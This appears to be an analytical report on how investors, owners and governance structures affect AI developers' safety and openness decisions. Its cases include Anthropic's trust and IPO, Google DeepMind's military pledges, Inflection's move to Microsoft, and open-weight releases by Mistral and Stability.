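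The trust has no general power to stop a release. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that, according to Anthropic's registration statement, trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. They can give advice and replace directors who ignore it. This is slower and less targeted than the power of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a particular model. Kevin Frazier, who directs an AI law programme at the University of Texas, found no explicit rule in Anthropic's prospectus on who has the final say over releasing a dangerous model. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes him calling the choice of trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

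The board has its own safety and risk committee. Its members in October were Narasimhan and Liddell, and the trust appears to have chosen both. They are better placed than the trustees to ask for test results or delay a decision, but they need other directors' support to overrule management.

Four people were trustees when the shares went on sale. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health charity, chairs the trust. Richard Fontaine heads a national security think tank, Ben Bernanke used to chair the Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs is a Harvard astrophysicist. Mowshowitz thinks they look like a sound governance body but not an AI safety body. A trustee without a technical background can notice that managers are rushing, but would probably have to rely on Anthropic's own staff to tell them whether a test result was alarming.

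The trustees' independence also has limits. Anthropic's founders helped select the first trustees. Existing trustees now elect new ones by majority vote, after notifying a board committee that includes Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and Dario's sister. Trustees serve one-year terms, which they can renew indefinitely. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) reports that one trustee, the former judge Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, left in August 2026 to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. Nothing suggests that he favoured the company as a trustee, but a trustee who might later want a well-paid job there has a reason to stay on good terms with its managers.

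### The kill switch

Anthropic's structure has included a kill switch, which lets a large majority of stockholders remove a mission guardian, a person or body with no financial stake that can overrule investors to protect a company's stated purpose. Lawyers who helped design the trust described this power as a safeguard for stockholders in the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). The required majority would rise as the company gained experience and its technology became more powerful. Before the listing, it was reportedly 85%.

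A kill switch makes it easier to raise money because investors risk less if they can remove reckless or incompetent guardians. An academic paper covered by Fortune (2026) judged Anthropic's structure better than OpenAI's and identified the kill switch as the key difference. One objection is that investors are most likely to use the switch when the guardians are doing their job, because that is when safety costs the most money.

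The details were hard to check because Anthropic had not published the trust agreement. loops found nothing in the September 2026 version of Anthropic's charter that let other stockholders overrule the trust. The charter allowed the trust's special stock to become ordinary stock, but only with the consent of the trust and large majorities of several classes of stock. loops inferred that the stockholders' power to overrule the trust must be in the trust agreement. A separate voting agreement, also unpublished, might limit which directors the trust can choose.

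As late as October 22, a Wall Street Journal article in Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) described the trust as opaque and its terms as undisclosed, and reported that it could block important company decisions. This seems inconsistent with the trust's lack of authority over strategy, unless "block" refers to its influence through the directors or to a power in the unpublished agreement. According to loops, Anthropic must warn the trust before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. The warning gives the trust time to act through the directors it has chosen.

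The October filing made clearer who can now overrule the trust. As Mowshowitz reads it, the founders and employees can do so together, so they could end or weaken the trust's control even if many outside investors wanted to keep it. Giving employees this role is presumably part of the purpose of their Class E stock, which votes only on specified protections.

Outside investors seem to have much less power over the trust than before. If ending the trust still took 85% and the general vote decided the matter, they could not end it alone, because all the Class A shares together have 49.9% of the votes. The founders' Class F shares have 50.1%, so the founders would need the other 34.9% from Class A, or about 70% of its votes. The filing may count the votes differently, but investors would need the founders' agreement under any rule that gives Class F its full weight.

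Giving employees a say protects the trust from founders who change their minds, as long as the staff still care about the mission. OpenAI's crisis in 2023, when most of the staff sided with Altman against the board, is a reason to doubt that they will. Anthropic's employees could face a similar choice, but unlike OpenAI's staff, they would have a formal vote.

### Gulf money

In July 2025 WIRED published a memo in which Dario Amodei told staff that Anthropic would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. He had often warned about authoritarian governments gaining power through AI, and the year before, CNBC had reported that Anthropic had ruled out Saudi money on national security grounds. Amodei wrote that he was not thrilled about the change but thought "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult rule to run a business on.

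He estimated that investors in the region had $100 billion or more available, and he expected Anthropic to struggle to stay among the leading developers without some of it. He wanted purely financial investments that gave investors no control, but he admitted that Anthropic's hope of further money could still give them some influence. Qatar's sovereign wealth fund joined a funding round that September.

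The memo shows that the need for capital overrode a preference about whose money to accept. It does not show that investors changed a decision about safety or openness, since Anthropic had no obligation to the Gulf funds when Amodei decided. The memo also contains a prediction that later evidence could confirm or refute. If Anthropic ever relaxed a restriction that a Gulf government disliked shortly before that government's fund invested again, the "soft power" Amodei worried about would be a plausible explanation.

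### The revised scaling policy

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, when the company was worth about $4 billion. The policy linked more capable models to stricter safeguards. According to a passage quoted in *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if the models became more capable before the necessary safeguards were ready. The same article reports that employees told one critic more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company like Ulysses tied to the mast as he sailed past the sirens.

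In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development unilaterally. In its revised policy, it promised regular public risk reports and said it would delay development if it both led the field and saw a significant danger of catastrophe. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". He denied that Anthropic had given in to commercial pressure.

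Critics have a strong case that this was a broken promise. The original commitment was definite, employees relied on it, and Anthropic dropped it just as its models approached the dangers it was meant to address. Anthropic had announced a $30 billion funding round less than two weeks earlier. Supporters reply that a pause by one careful company could leave less careful ones in the lead, and that a company should not keep a promise it no longer thinks will make anyone safer.

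It is unclear whether investors influenced the change. No known contract term or threat forced Anthropic to make it, and Kaplan's account suggests that competition was the reason. Given the funding round, it is reasonable to suspect financial pressure, since investors were unlikely to welcome a rule that could stop the company from training its next model. But Anthropic had repeatedly raised money under the old rule.

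Anthropic's scaling policy required the board to consult the trust before changing it, but not to get the trust's consent. The Ulysses comparison was therefore misleading from the start, because Ulysses could not untie himself, whereas the board could change the policy. A clause in the charter would have been harder to remove than a policy commitment.

### The dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic risked a contract worth up to $200 million by refusing to let the military use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon's decision to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk was a larger threat, because it could force defence contractors to stop using Claude in their military work. Until then the government had mostly reserved such treatment for companies with ties to foreign adversaries.

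Reuters reported in March 2026 that some investors were pressing Anthropic's leaders to calm the dispute. Amodei had discussed it with Andy Jassy, the chief executive of Amazon, which is a major investor, supplier and customer of Anthropic. Asking a chief executive to be more diplomatic is milder than asking him to drop the restrictions, but the first request can amount to the second if the other side won't settle until the restrictions are dropped.

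Anthropic kept both restrictions and went to court. In August a federal court in California ruled that the Pentagon's designation was unlawful retaliation, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. Even so, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might value the stock less highly if they thought Anthropic's public mission would lead to more such conflicts.

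This is the best evidence that Anthropic will accept a loss that investors dislike. The company had a specific preference and held to it against powerful opponents. Holding out was easier because the contract was small next to Anthropic's total revenue and the publicity attracted new users to Claude. Anthropic's leaders may also have expected to win in court, or to lose valued staff if they gave in.

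The refusal came before the founders held 50.1% of the votes, so the new share structure can't explain it. Preferred stockholders still elected a director at the time. The founders' determination and Anthropic's ability to raise money elsewhere probably mattered more than any clause in the charter.

### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, but decided not to offer it to the general public. It gave selected companies and open-source groups access, with up to $100 million of free use, so that they could fix their own software before attackers had similar tools.

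The decision cost Anthropic sales of what was then its most capable model. It was a fairly mild test of the company's defences against its largest investors, because Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia were all among the partners with early access. Such firms often invest partly to get early access, so a restricted release could suit them better than a general one.

Kahn reports that the trustees advise Anthropic's leaders on major decisions, especially those involving AI's risks. A release like this one clearly falls within that role. But advice that agrees with what managers already want reveals little about the trust's power. Showing that the trust made a difference would require evidence that the founders preferred a wider release and that the trustees, or the directors they had elected, changed the founders' minds.

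This case counts against the claim that a company with outside investors will always sell its best model as soon as it can. It does not show that investors applied pressure or that the company resisted it, because no investor is known to have demanded a general release.

### Slowing down only with the rest of the industry

The registration statement confirmed that Anthropic does not plan to slow its development much by itself. Mowshowitz reads it as accepting one part of the proposals known as "Pacing the Frontier", which is to let outside evaluators work inside the company. Anthropic thinks the rest must apply across the industry. (Antitrust law restricts what competitors can agree among themselves, so a joint slowdown may need the government's help.)

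Anthropic also told investors that its business would lose to rivals if it failed to use AI to build better AI. Mowshowitz calls this the core of its business plan. A company that believes this has a strong commercial reason to continue even when it is uneasy about the risks, and the same belief would push its competitors to continue too.

The audience plausibly affected the wording. A company selling shares wants to sound like a safe investment, and Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic played down both the danger of AI and its own willingness to pay for safety. He complains that it mentioned existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice. But Kaplan had made the same argument about competitors eight months earlier, so the policy itself did not come from the share sale.

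Anthropic's pause on general releases in November was more cautious than that position might suggest, but the two are compatible because a company can withhold a finished model from the public while developing the next one. Pausing releases protects people from misuse of the new model, but it does much less to reduce the danger that developers will lose control of the systems they use internally.

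### How supporters and critics read these decisions

Supporters of Anthropic's structure can point out that the company made sacrifices, defying the Pentagon and holding back Mythos, while it still depended on private investors for money. The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported that Anthropic then asked its stockholders to approve the founders' voting control, and they evidently agreed. Investors in a strong bargaining position would have been more likely to ask for votes than to give them away.

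Critics answer that none of this shows that the trust has any effect. It has never publicly blocked a decision, and the founders can outvote it with the employees' help. Anthropic was cautious when the founders wanted caution, as with Mythos, and dropped its promise to pause unilaterally when they no longer wanted to make it. On this view, the share classes protect the founders' judgement, good or bad, from everyone else.

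The critics are right that the five cases don't show whether the founders or the trust would win a dispute, because the two didn't publicly disagree in any of them. The supporters are right on the narrower point that investors have not visibly forced Anthropic to abandon a safety measure. A trust can also have influence without a public veto, since managers may drop a plan they expect directors chosen by the trustees to reject. Outsiders can't tell whether this happens or the trust never objects to anything. Publishing the trust agreement would only partly help. A record of the trustees' advice, even if released after a delay, would be more useful.

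### What the listing changed

The listing took away the investors' only reserved board seat. Until then, holders of voting preferred stock elected one director, Yasmin Razavi, and holders of common stock elected Dario and Daniela Amodei. All three seats now depend on the general vote, which the founders control. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that the aim was to insulate Anthropic's leaders from outside shareholders, and the new structure, as written, does this very well.

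Public ownership brings other pressures. Anthropic's managers will now face the quarterly earnings forecasts that Caskey and Ozel linked to workplace injuries. The listing also lowers the minimum shareholding needed to sue over how the directors balance profit and mission. Employees will be able to follow the value of their shares daily and eventually sell them easily. If a safety decision made the share price fall sharply, the holders of the Class E votes would be among those who lost money.

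The largest partners still have no votes. According to Zinner, Amazon owned 14.6% of Anthropic's stock after the sale and Google owned 13.4%, all of it nonvoting Class N stock. Seven companies bought another $26 billion of Class N stock alongside the public offering, and five of them already sell Anthropic chips or computing capacity, directly or through partners. Their contracts give them rights that their shares do not, such as the right to set conditions for Anthropic to draw on financing or to decide what happens if it doesn't pay its rent. Zinner points out that these rights do not show that any supplier has used them to apply pressure.

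Because of the sale, Anthropic no longer has to meet partners' milestones to receive $12.5 billion of funding. Google had agreed to provide up to $20 billion more if Anthropic met certain terms, and it paid $10 billion of this by buying shares. The chipmaker AMD had promised to buy up to $5 billion of stock as Anthropic put AMD's chips into use, and it paid half of that at once.

Anthropic's spending commitments are a more serious constraint. It has agreed to spend roughly $900 billion over many years, nearly all of it on computing, and $70.7 billion of that is due in the twelve months after September 2026. Its revenue in the third quarter was $16.8 billion, or about $67 billion a year at the same pace. If Anthropic paused sales for a long time, it would still owe most of this money but have much less income.

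Anthropic could afford one for now, because it expected to keep about $117 billion from the listing and the private sale, more than enough to cover the first year's commitments even without revenue. Few of the other companies that faced pressure from investors had anything like this much money, least of all NSO. But Anthropic's commitments grow as it orders more computers, and it will have to pay for many of them before it knows whether the models they train are safe to sell.

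## What happens to safety promises when a larger company buys the developer?

Unlike Anthropic's founders, who kept control of their company while taking investors' money, the founders of DeepMind, a London AI laboratory, gave up control when they sold the company to Google in January 2014. They relied instead on promises Google made as part of the sale, including one that nobody would use DeepMind's technology for military purposes. Google now sells AI that DeepMind develops to the Pentagon for classified work.

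### The terms of the sale

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in 2010 to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). Google bought it for $400 million, according to Sifted, a news site about European start-ups, but Hodson's *DeepMind and Google* puts the price at $600 million. Hodson interviewed 25 people, most of them anonymously. They said DeepMind did not have to sell, because it had plenty of cash and a plan to pay for research by designing games. But Hassabis wanted Google's money and computers, and he spent much of 2013 negotiating for them, hoping to keep control.

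Hassabis has said that the sale agreement ruled out using any DeepMind technology for "military or intelligence purposes". Alex Turner, a research scientist at DeepMind until June 2026, quotes this wording in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*. A separate contract, the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, gave an ethics board control of any AGI that DeepMind built. According to Hodson's sources, senior London barristers drafted this contract, all three founders sat on the board, and Google could not take over DeepMind's most important technology unilaterally.

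Few companies get terms like these from a buyer. Google and DeepMind never published them, so outsiders don't know who had the right to enforce them. The founders could have sued if they held that right personally. The promise was much weaker if only DeepMind held it, because the sole shareholder of a British company can normally replace its directors, and the new directors could drop the company's claim.

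### The ethics board and the talks about independence

In 2016 Hassabis described an internal board of philosophers, lawyers and businesspeople, and said DeepMind would probably name them "shortly", according to *How Google Plans to Solve Artificial Intelligence* (2016). The names were still secret three years later. The New York Times has reported that Elon Musk hosted a meeting of an ethics board in 2015 at SpaceX, his rocket company. That December he helped to found OpenAI, a direct competitor to DeepMind. The board that Hodson describes had authority over AGI, which did not exist, so it may never have had a decision to make.

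Google's first major intervention was in health care. DeepMind had built an app called Streams, which warned doctors when a patient was getting worse. Suleyman had promised in 2016 that patient data would never be linked to Google's products. In November 2018 Google announced that it would absorb the health division. DeepMind gave its partner hospitals three days' notice. A panel of outside experts was supposed to oversee the division, but one member, Mike Bracken, had already quit because he thought the panel was more for show than for oversight. According to Hodson, Bracken had asked for the powers of a non-executive director and Suleyman scoffed. DeepMind said it had no recollection of this.

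The hospitals had more power than the panel because DeepMind could not transfer their contracts to Google without their consent. Most agreed the following year, but one, in Yeovil, declined.

DeepMind's managers meanwhile spent years asking Google for more independence. Singh (2021), summarising a Wall Street Journal report in *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?*, writes that they proposed a partial spin-out and a legal structure like a nonprofit's. Their main leverage was their staff, many of whom felt more loyal to Hassabis than to Google. But DeepMind lost £282 million in 2017, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, covered the loss. Google ended the talks in April 2021. *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google* links the refusal to Google's wish to earn something from the research it had funded. Singh reports that an ethics board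 made up mostly of Google executives would review DeepMind's work from then on.

Hassabis later told his biographer that he had wanted safety arrangements that did not depend on trust, but had come to think them unrealistic. He said that even a governance board would probably fail in a real crisis, and that people who set firm limits years in advance are likely to choose the wrong ones. He decided he could do more by earning Google's trust and taking part in its decisions. In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, Turner (2026) replies that an executive faces the same pressure as a board, with less transparency and with shares and friendships at stake. Turner also notes that Hassabis reached this view only after Google had turned him down.

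Hassabis did gain influence. In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI laboratory, to compete better with Microsoft and others, and put him in charge of both. But the merger also made the 2014 military promise much more expensive to keep. The promise covered DeepMind's technology, which now included Gemini, the model on which Google was building its products. Keeping the promise would have meant not selling Gemini to any military.

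### The weapons pledge

Google made its own pledge about weapons in June 2018, after thousands of employees protested against Project Maven, in which the company's AI analysed drone footage for the Pentagon. Kelleher (2018), in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*, reported that Google would refuse projects likely to cause overall harm, including many kinds of weapons and surveillance. The published principles ruled out AI for weapons whose main purpose was to injure people, and for surveillance that violated international norms. Later that year, Google gave up its bid for a $10 billion military contract.

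By 2024 some DeepMind staff thought the company was breaking its promises, and they wrote to its leaders asking them to end military contracts. Four employees said they had received no meaningful answer, according to Engadget's *DeepMind workers urge Google to drop military contracts*. Google said that its contract with the Israeli government was not aimed at military work relevant to weapons or intelligence. On February 4, 2025, Google removed the prohibitions on weapons and surveillance from its principles, and Hassabis co-wrote the announcement.

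Perrigo (2025), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*, asked Hassabis whether he had compromised to get the chance to build AGI. Hassabis said he didn't think so. He argued that the world had become more dangerous and that nobody could assume democratic values would win. Anyone could now download a fairly good AI model and use it for anything, so a refusal by Google would prevent less than it once had. He also thought Google had a moral duty to help with cyber defence and biosecurity, where he considered it the best in the world.

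These are serious reasons for changing a policy, but Hassabis also said that nothing had changed about Google's principles, which he said had always required benefits to substantially outweigh harms. That is hard to accept, because the 2018 text listed uses Google would refuse whatever the benefits, and the 2025 text has no such list.

The change mattered in April 2026, when Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its AI on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose", according to Reuters' *Google signs classified AI deal with Pentagon, The Information reports* (2026). Under contract language Turner quotes, the AI "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. But Google has no right to veto the government's lawful decisions, and it must help adjust its safety filters when the government asks. Google said it was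 proud to support national security alongside other leading AI companies, according to the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026).

Turner had tried to prevent the deal with a 25-page proposal. Google's chief scientist would appoint seven people to review military contracts, and a yearly report would inform all of the company's AI staff if executives overrode their advice. Hassabis passed the proposal to two senior policy staff, who never gave Turner an assessment. Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026) reports that Google signed while its researchers were still protesting. Turner left in June. Another DeepMind engineer, Sofia Liguori, resigned over military contracts in the autumn (Biddle, *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, 2026).

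Google still turns down some military work. In February 2026 it withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms, after its entry had been selected. Turner cites records seen by Bloomberg that show an internal ethics review took place before the withdrawal, although Google officially blamed a lack of resources. A review like this works only if Google knows what a customer intends to do, and under the classified deal it often won't know.

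Google's ownership plausibly caused DeepMind to abandon its position on weapons. The 2014 promise is on record, the sale gave Google the final decision, and Google wants government customers for its cloud business. But Hassabis defends the change as his own view, and the government was also applying pressure. Geoffrey Hinton, an AI scientist who left Google in 2023, speculated that the company feared ill-treatment by the Trump administration. Outside stockholders are an unlikely cause, since Google's two founders hold most of Alphabet's votes. Anthropic had far more reason to worry about its investors but kept its restrictions.

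### Slower publication

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish. Papers on generative AI that the company considered strategic had to wait six months, and authors often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper should appear. One researcher said that DeepMind had blocked a paper because it made Gemini look less capable or less safe than its rivals. A person close to the company replied that the new rules spared people from working on papers DeepMind would never approve, and that it still published hundreds a year.

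DeepMind researchers were already complaining about layers of internal approval in 2019, when the stated worry was that talk of AGI would frighten the public. In late 2022, before the merger with Google Brain, Hassabis told TIME that DeepMind might soon have to share less, partly because some people read its research and contributed nothing in return. OpenAI stopped describing its best models at about the same time.

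The evidence does not show that Google's ownership caused DeepMind's tighter publication rules. DeepMind had never promised to publish everything, and competition explains the timing better. The blocked paper about Gemini would be stronger evidence, because a laboratory with no product to sell would have had less reason to hide the result, but the account of the blocking relies on anonymous testimony.

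### AlphaFold 3

The evidence is much better for AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes. DeepMind published the code of AlphaFold 2 in 2021, and scientists around the world built on it. Later that year DeepMind spun out Isomorphic Labs, a sister company under Alphabet, to use the technology for drug discovery. Hassabis ran both companies. In January 2024 Isomorphic signed agreements with the drug companies Eli Lilly and Novartis that could be worth nearly $3 billion.

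Four months later DeepMind and Isomorphic described AlphaFold 3 in the journal Nature without releasing its code. The new version could also predict how proteins bind to other molecules, including drugs. Scientists could use it free on a website, but only for non-commercial work and a small number of predictions a day. They could not test their own new drug molecules. More than 1,000 people signed a letter of protest. Roland Dunbrack, who reviewed the paper, said he had asked for the code and never received it.

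DeepMind gave both biosecurity and commercial reasons for the restrictions. It had consulted experts about biological weapons, and Nature also cited biosecurity when it defended its decision to publish the paper without code. Pushmeet Kohli, who led DeepMind's scientific work, told Nature that the company also had to balance scientists' access against Isomorphic's ability to pursue commercial drug discovery. The limits on the website fit the commercial reason better, since they kept outsiders from using it for the task that Isomorphic was selling.

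Days after the protest, DeepMind promised to release the code within six months, and it did so in November 2024. Academics can download the code and apply for the model's weights, but neither is available for commercial use. By the time of the release, other companies had begun to publish models of similar ability, so keeping the code secret gave DeepMind less of an advantage.

This is a documented case of an owner's commercial interests delaying an open release. DeepMind had published the previous version, Isomorphic had obligations to its partners, and an executive involved named Isomorphic's business as a reason. However, there is no sign that Google overruled anyone. Hassabis led both companies and may have thought that developing new drugs justified the delay.

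### Military robots

Google's purchases have also moved technology away from the military. In late 2013 it bought Schaft, a Japanese robotics firm, and Boston Dynamics, an American one with US military contracts. *Inside Google's Mysterious Ethics Board* (Lin and Selinger, 2014) counts seven robotics companies that Google bought that December alone, and mentions public speculation that the company was building a robot army.

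Schaft's founders had left the University of Tokyo, which did not accept military funding, to enter a rescue-robot contest run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Their robot won the trials in December 2013. Under Google, Schaft first gave up DARPA's funding and then, in June 2014, withdrew from the finals to work on its first commercial product. Google said Boston Dynamics would honour its existing military contracts, but that Google itself did not plan to become a military contractor.

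Google's preference probably changed what both firms worked on. It cost Google little, because Google wanted robots for businesses and consumers, and the military contracts were tiny compared with its advertising revenue. The preference protected the firms' technology only while Google owned them, and Google sold Boston Dynamics to SoftBank in 2017 and closed Schaft in 2018.

### Hiring the staff instead of buying the company

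A larger company can avoid a developer's legal protections by hiring its staff and licensing its models instead of buying the company. Mustafa Suleyman left Google in 2022 and co-founded Inflection AI, a public benefit corporation that made a chatbot called Pi. In 2023 Inflection raised $1.3 billion from investors including Microsoft, at a valuation of $4 billion. In March 2024 Suleyman and another co-founder, Karén Simonyan, moved to Microsoft to run a new AI division, and most of Inflection's 70 employees followed. Microsoft paid Inflection about $650 million, mainly to license its models, and Inflection used the money to repay its investors.

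Microsoft bought no shares in Inflection, so stockholders had no merger to vote on. Inflection remained a public benefit corporation, and its directors still had to balance profit against the public benefit, but they now had few staff and a business that others could largely reproduce. Microsoft had the former employees and the right to use the models without taking on that duty. Inflection could not have used noncompete agreements to keep its employees from joining a competitor, because it is based in California, which does not enforce them. Its stockholders could in theory have sued over how the directors balanced profit and public benefit, but they had just got their money back.

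Britain's competition authority treated the arrangement as a merger, then cleared it because Inflection had few British users. Its review was about competition, so it had no reason to examine whether Inflection had kept its public purpose.

Nothing suggests that Microsoft dropped a particular safety measure of Inflection's. The case matters because the same method would work against much stronger structures, and Microsoft had prepared to use it on OpenAI four months earlier. A developer can partly protect itself by writing safety conditions into any licence it grants, since these contractually bind the buyer, but it can't attach conditions to employees who leave.

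### Ben & Jerry's and Unilever

The best-documented promise of this kind dates from 2000, when the consumer goods company Unilever bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's for $326 million and agreed to an independent board that would choose its own successors. According to Fried and Reiter in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, the directors could override Unilever to protect the brand's integrity and its "social mission". Unilever kept responsibility for financial and operational decisions. It also reportedly had to pay the legal costs if the directors sued to enforce the agreement.

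For about twenty years, Ben & Jerry's and Unilever settled their disagreements in private. In July 2021, Ben & Jerry's announced, over Unilever's objections, that it would not renew the licence of the company that made and sold its ice cream in Israel. Ben & Jerry's did not want its products sold in the occupied Palestinian territories, and the licensee refused to stop selling them there. Several American states sold their Unilever investments in protest, and the licensee sued.

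In June 2022 Unilever settled with the licensee by giving him the permanent right to sell Ben & Jerry's under its Hebrew and Arabic names in Israel and the territories. Unilever argued that this was an operational decision and therefore its own to make. The independent directors sued within a week and accused Unilever of freezing their pay. In August a federal judge in New York refused to suspend the deal because the harm the directors feared was too speculative. Unilever and the directors settled that December.

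Unilever won on the question that started the dispute. Fried and Reiter point out that the directors got the opposite of what they wanted, since sales that could have stopped when the licence ran out can now continue indefinitely. They warn that directors who guard a company's mission can damage both that mission and investors. They also link the dispute to the resignation of Unilever's chief executive and the loss of billions of dollars in market value. That probably overstates the dispute's role, because investors were also angry about Unilever's failed £50 billion bid for another company in January 2022.

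In 2024 Ben & Jerry's sued again, saying that Unilever had broken the settlement by stopping the brand from speaking in support of Palestinian refugees. Unilever spun off its ice cream business in 2025, so the independent directors now deal with a different owner.

### What would make a promise enforceable

The agreement named Ben & Jerry's directors as the people who could enforce it, and Unilever could not replace them with people of its own choosing. DeepMind's founders seem to have lacked both advantages. The directors could also claim their court costs from Unilever, although a buyer can pay such claims late. An AI developer could avoid late payment by having the buyer put money for legal costs into a separate account on the day of the sale. When Network Associates bought PGP, Phil Zimmermann had no comparable right to insist that the company keep publishing the code, and could only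 resign.

The directors lacked an effective remedy. Unilever had already transferred the rights when the directors sued, and courts are reluctant to undo a completed deal with a third party. A duty to give notice, like the one OpenAI's nonprofit owes California's attorney general, would have helped. So would a penalty that takes effect without a judge having to predict the harm. DeepMind's agreement could have provided, for example, that if Google sold the technology to an army, the founders would regain the right to use everything they had built and take it elsewhere.

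The wording of a promise also matters. Unilever won partly because the agreement gave one side authority over operations and the other authority over the social mission, and a single decision could involve both. The hospitals that used Streams had a much simpler right, since DeepMind could not move their contracts without their signatures. A promise about military use would need to be similarly precise about which products it covers, whether it survives a merger with another laboratory, and whether a sale through a cloud service counts.

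Buyers will pay less for a company with safety terms attached, or will buy a different one. Founders therefore have the best chance of getting these terms while they still have money and other offers, as DeepMind's founders did in 2013. Hassabis had less leverage by 2021, when he was asking for independence from Google, because Google was already paying his staff.

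## Does investor money lead developers to stop releasing model weights?

Investor money does not reliably lead developers to stop releasing model weights. Mistral, a French company, released more weights as it raised more money, and China's DeepSeek kept releasing them after it first took outside money. Meta and Alibaba withheld the weights of leading models without any known change in who owned or financed them. What a company sells and how its models compare with the best ones explain these decisions better.

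A company that needs revenue can also release a model's weights under a stricter licence and still call the model open. The Apache 2.0 licence lets anyone use, change and sell a model without paying a fee, but other licences forbid commercial use or require large companies to pay.

### How open weights can make money

The main drawback of publishing weights is that other companies can sell access to the same model. This matters little to some businesses. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder, argued in July 2024 that selling access to models was not Meta's business, so giving them away did not undercut its revenue. He also wanted to avoid depending on a competitor's closed model. Free models make it harder for rivals to charge for theirs, which can suit a company that earns its money elsewhere.

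A developer may have good commercial reasons to charge for its newest model and release the previous one's weights for free. Suppose it could make $100 million in profit by selling access to a closed model. If it publishes the weights, competitors offer the same model and that profit falls to $40 million. Its investors are still better off if publishing brings in more than $60 million in profit from other business, such as renting out computers or adapting the model for customers. A year later, when better models exist, the closed version might earn only $20 million and the open version $8 million, so publishing would need to bring in only a little more than $12 million from other business.

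Alibaba has this kind of other business, a large cloud service. In August 2026, the state newspaper China Daily celebrated the popularity of the company's Qwen models in *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026), and some of the people who download them will presumably rent Alibaba's computers. Hardware makers also benefit from open models. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) recommends running the model at home on two of Apple's most powerful desktop computers.

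### Companies funded by venture capital

Stability AI, a London company, became famous in August 2022 when it published the weights of Stable Diffusion, a model that makes images from text. Its founder, Emad Mostaque, wanted anyone to be able to run such models. Two months later, the company raised $101 million from investors including Coatue and Lightspeed. Forbes reported that Stability expected about $11 million in revenue and $153 million in costs in 2023.

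In the autumn of 2023 Coatue pressed Mostaque to resign, according to Bloomberg. It reportedly complained about Stability's finances and the loss of senior managers, not about open weights. That December Stability began charging businesses to use its newer models, though it still published the weights. Mostaque left in March 2024. He wrote that he held a majority of the votes and had resigned because power over AI was too concentrated. If he did hold a majority, his investors could not have dismissed him, but they could refuse to invest more money.

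Stability kept releasing model weights without him. In June 2024, investors including Coatue and Lightspeed put in new money and installed a new chief executive, and the company released the weights of Stable Diffusion 3 Medium the same month. Users complained about the licence, so Stability made the model free for businesses with less than $1 million in yearly revenue. In October it released a larger model on the same terms. Stability plausibly started charging because it needed money, but no one has shown that investors made it withhold any weights.

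Mistral's partnership with Microsoft initially appears to link investor money to closed weights. Mistral, founded in Paris in 2023, released its first model under the Apache 2.0 license. In February 2024 it announced Mistral Large, its best model at the time, but did not release the weights. The same day, it announced that Microsoft would sell the model on its cloud and invest €15 million in the company. Critics accused Mistral of abandoning openness for a large American company.

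But Mistral had already started selling access to a closed model, Mistral Medium, in December 2023. Microsoft's €15 million would also have bought less than 1% of a company worth about €2 billion. The prospect of selling through Microsoft's cloud may have made a closed model more attractive, since open weights would let every rival cloud offer the same model. But that prospect can't explain why Mistral began closing models, unless the companies had been discussing such terms for months.

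Mistral's later releases also count against the idea that it sold its openness to investors:

| Model | Announced | What happened to the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | February 2024 | Closed |
| Mistral Large 2 | July 2024 | Published for research, with a paid licence for commercial use |
| Mistral Large 3 | December 2025 | Published under Apache 2.0 |
| Mistral Large 4 | October 2026 | Published about three weeks after the model's preview |

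Between the second and third of these, Mistral raised €1.7 billion, most of it from the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML. Mistral kept some other models closed during this period, including Mistral Medium 3 in May 2025, so the trend had exceptions. Its licensing may also have become stricter again with Large 4. Le Recul's *Mistral Large 4* (2026) found that Mistral's documentation listed Apache 2.0 for the previous model but no licence yet for Large 4, and Franzen (2026), in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk’, a 1-trillion parameter text output model*, expected Mistral to write its own.

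Publishing the weights is now part of what Mistral sells. Nolan (2026) reports in *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model* that the company was marketing Large 4 to businesses that feared losing access to closed AI. A customer that has the weights can keep running the model whatever Mistral, its investors or a foreign government later decides. Mistral also quotes the American contractor Booz Allen, which likes being able to adapt the model for clients who must keep their data in a particular place. Mistral can charge for help adapting the model even when the weights are public.

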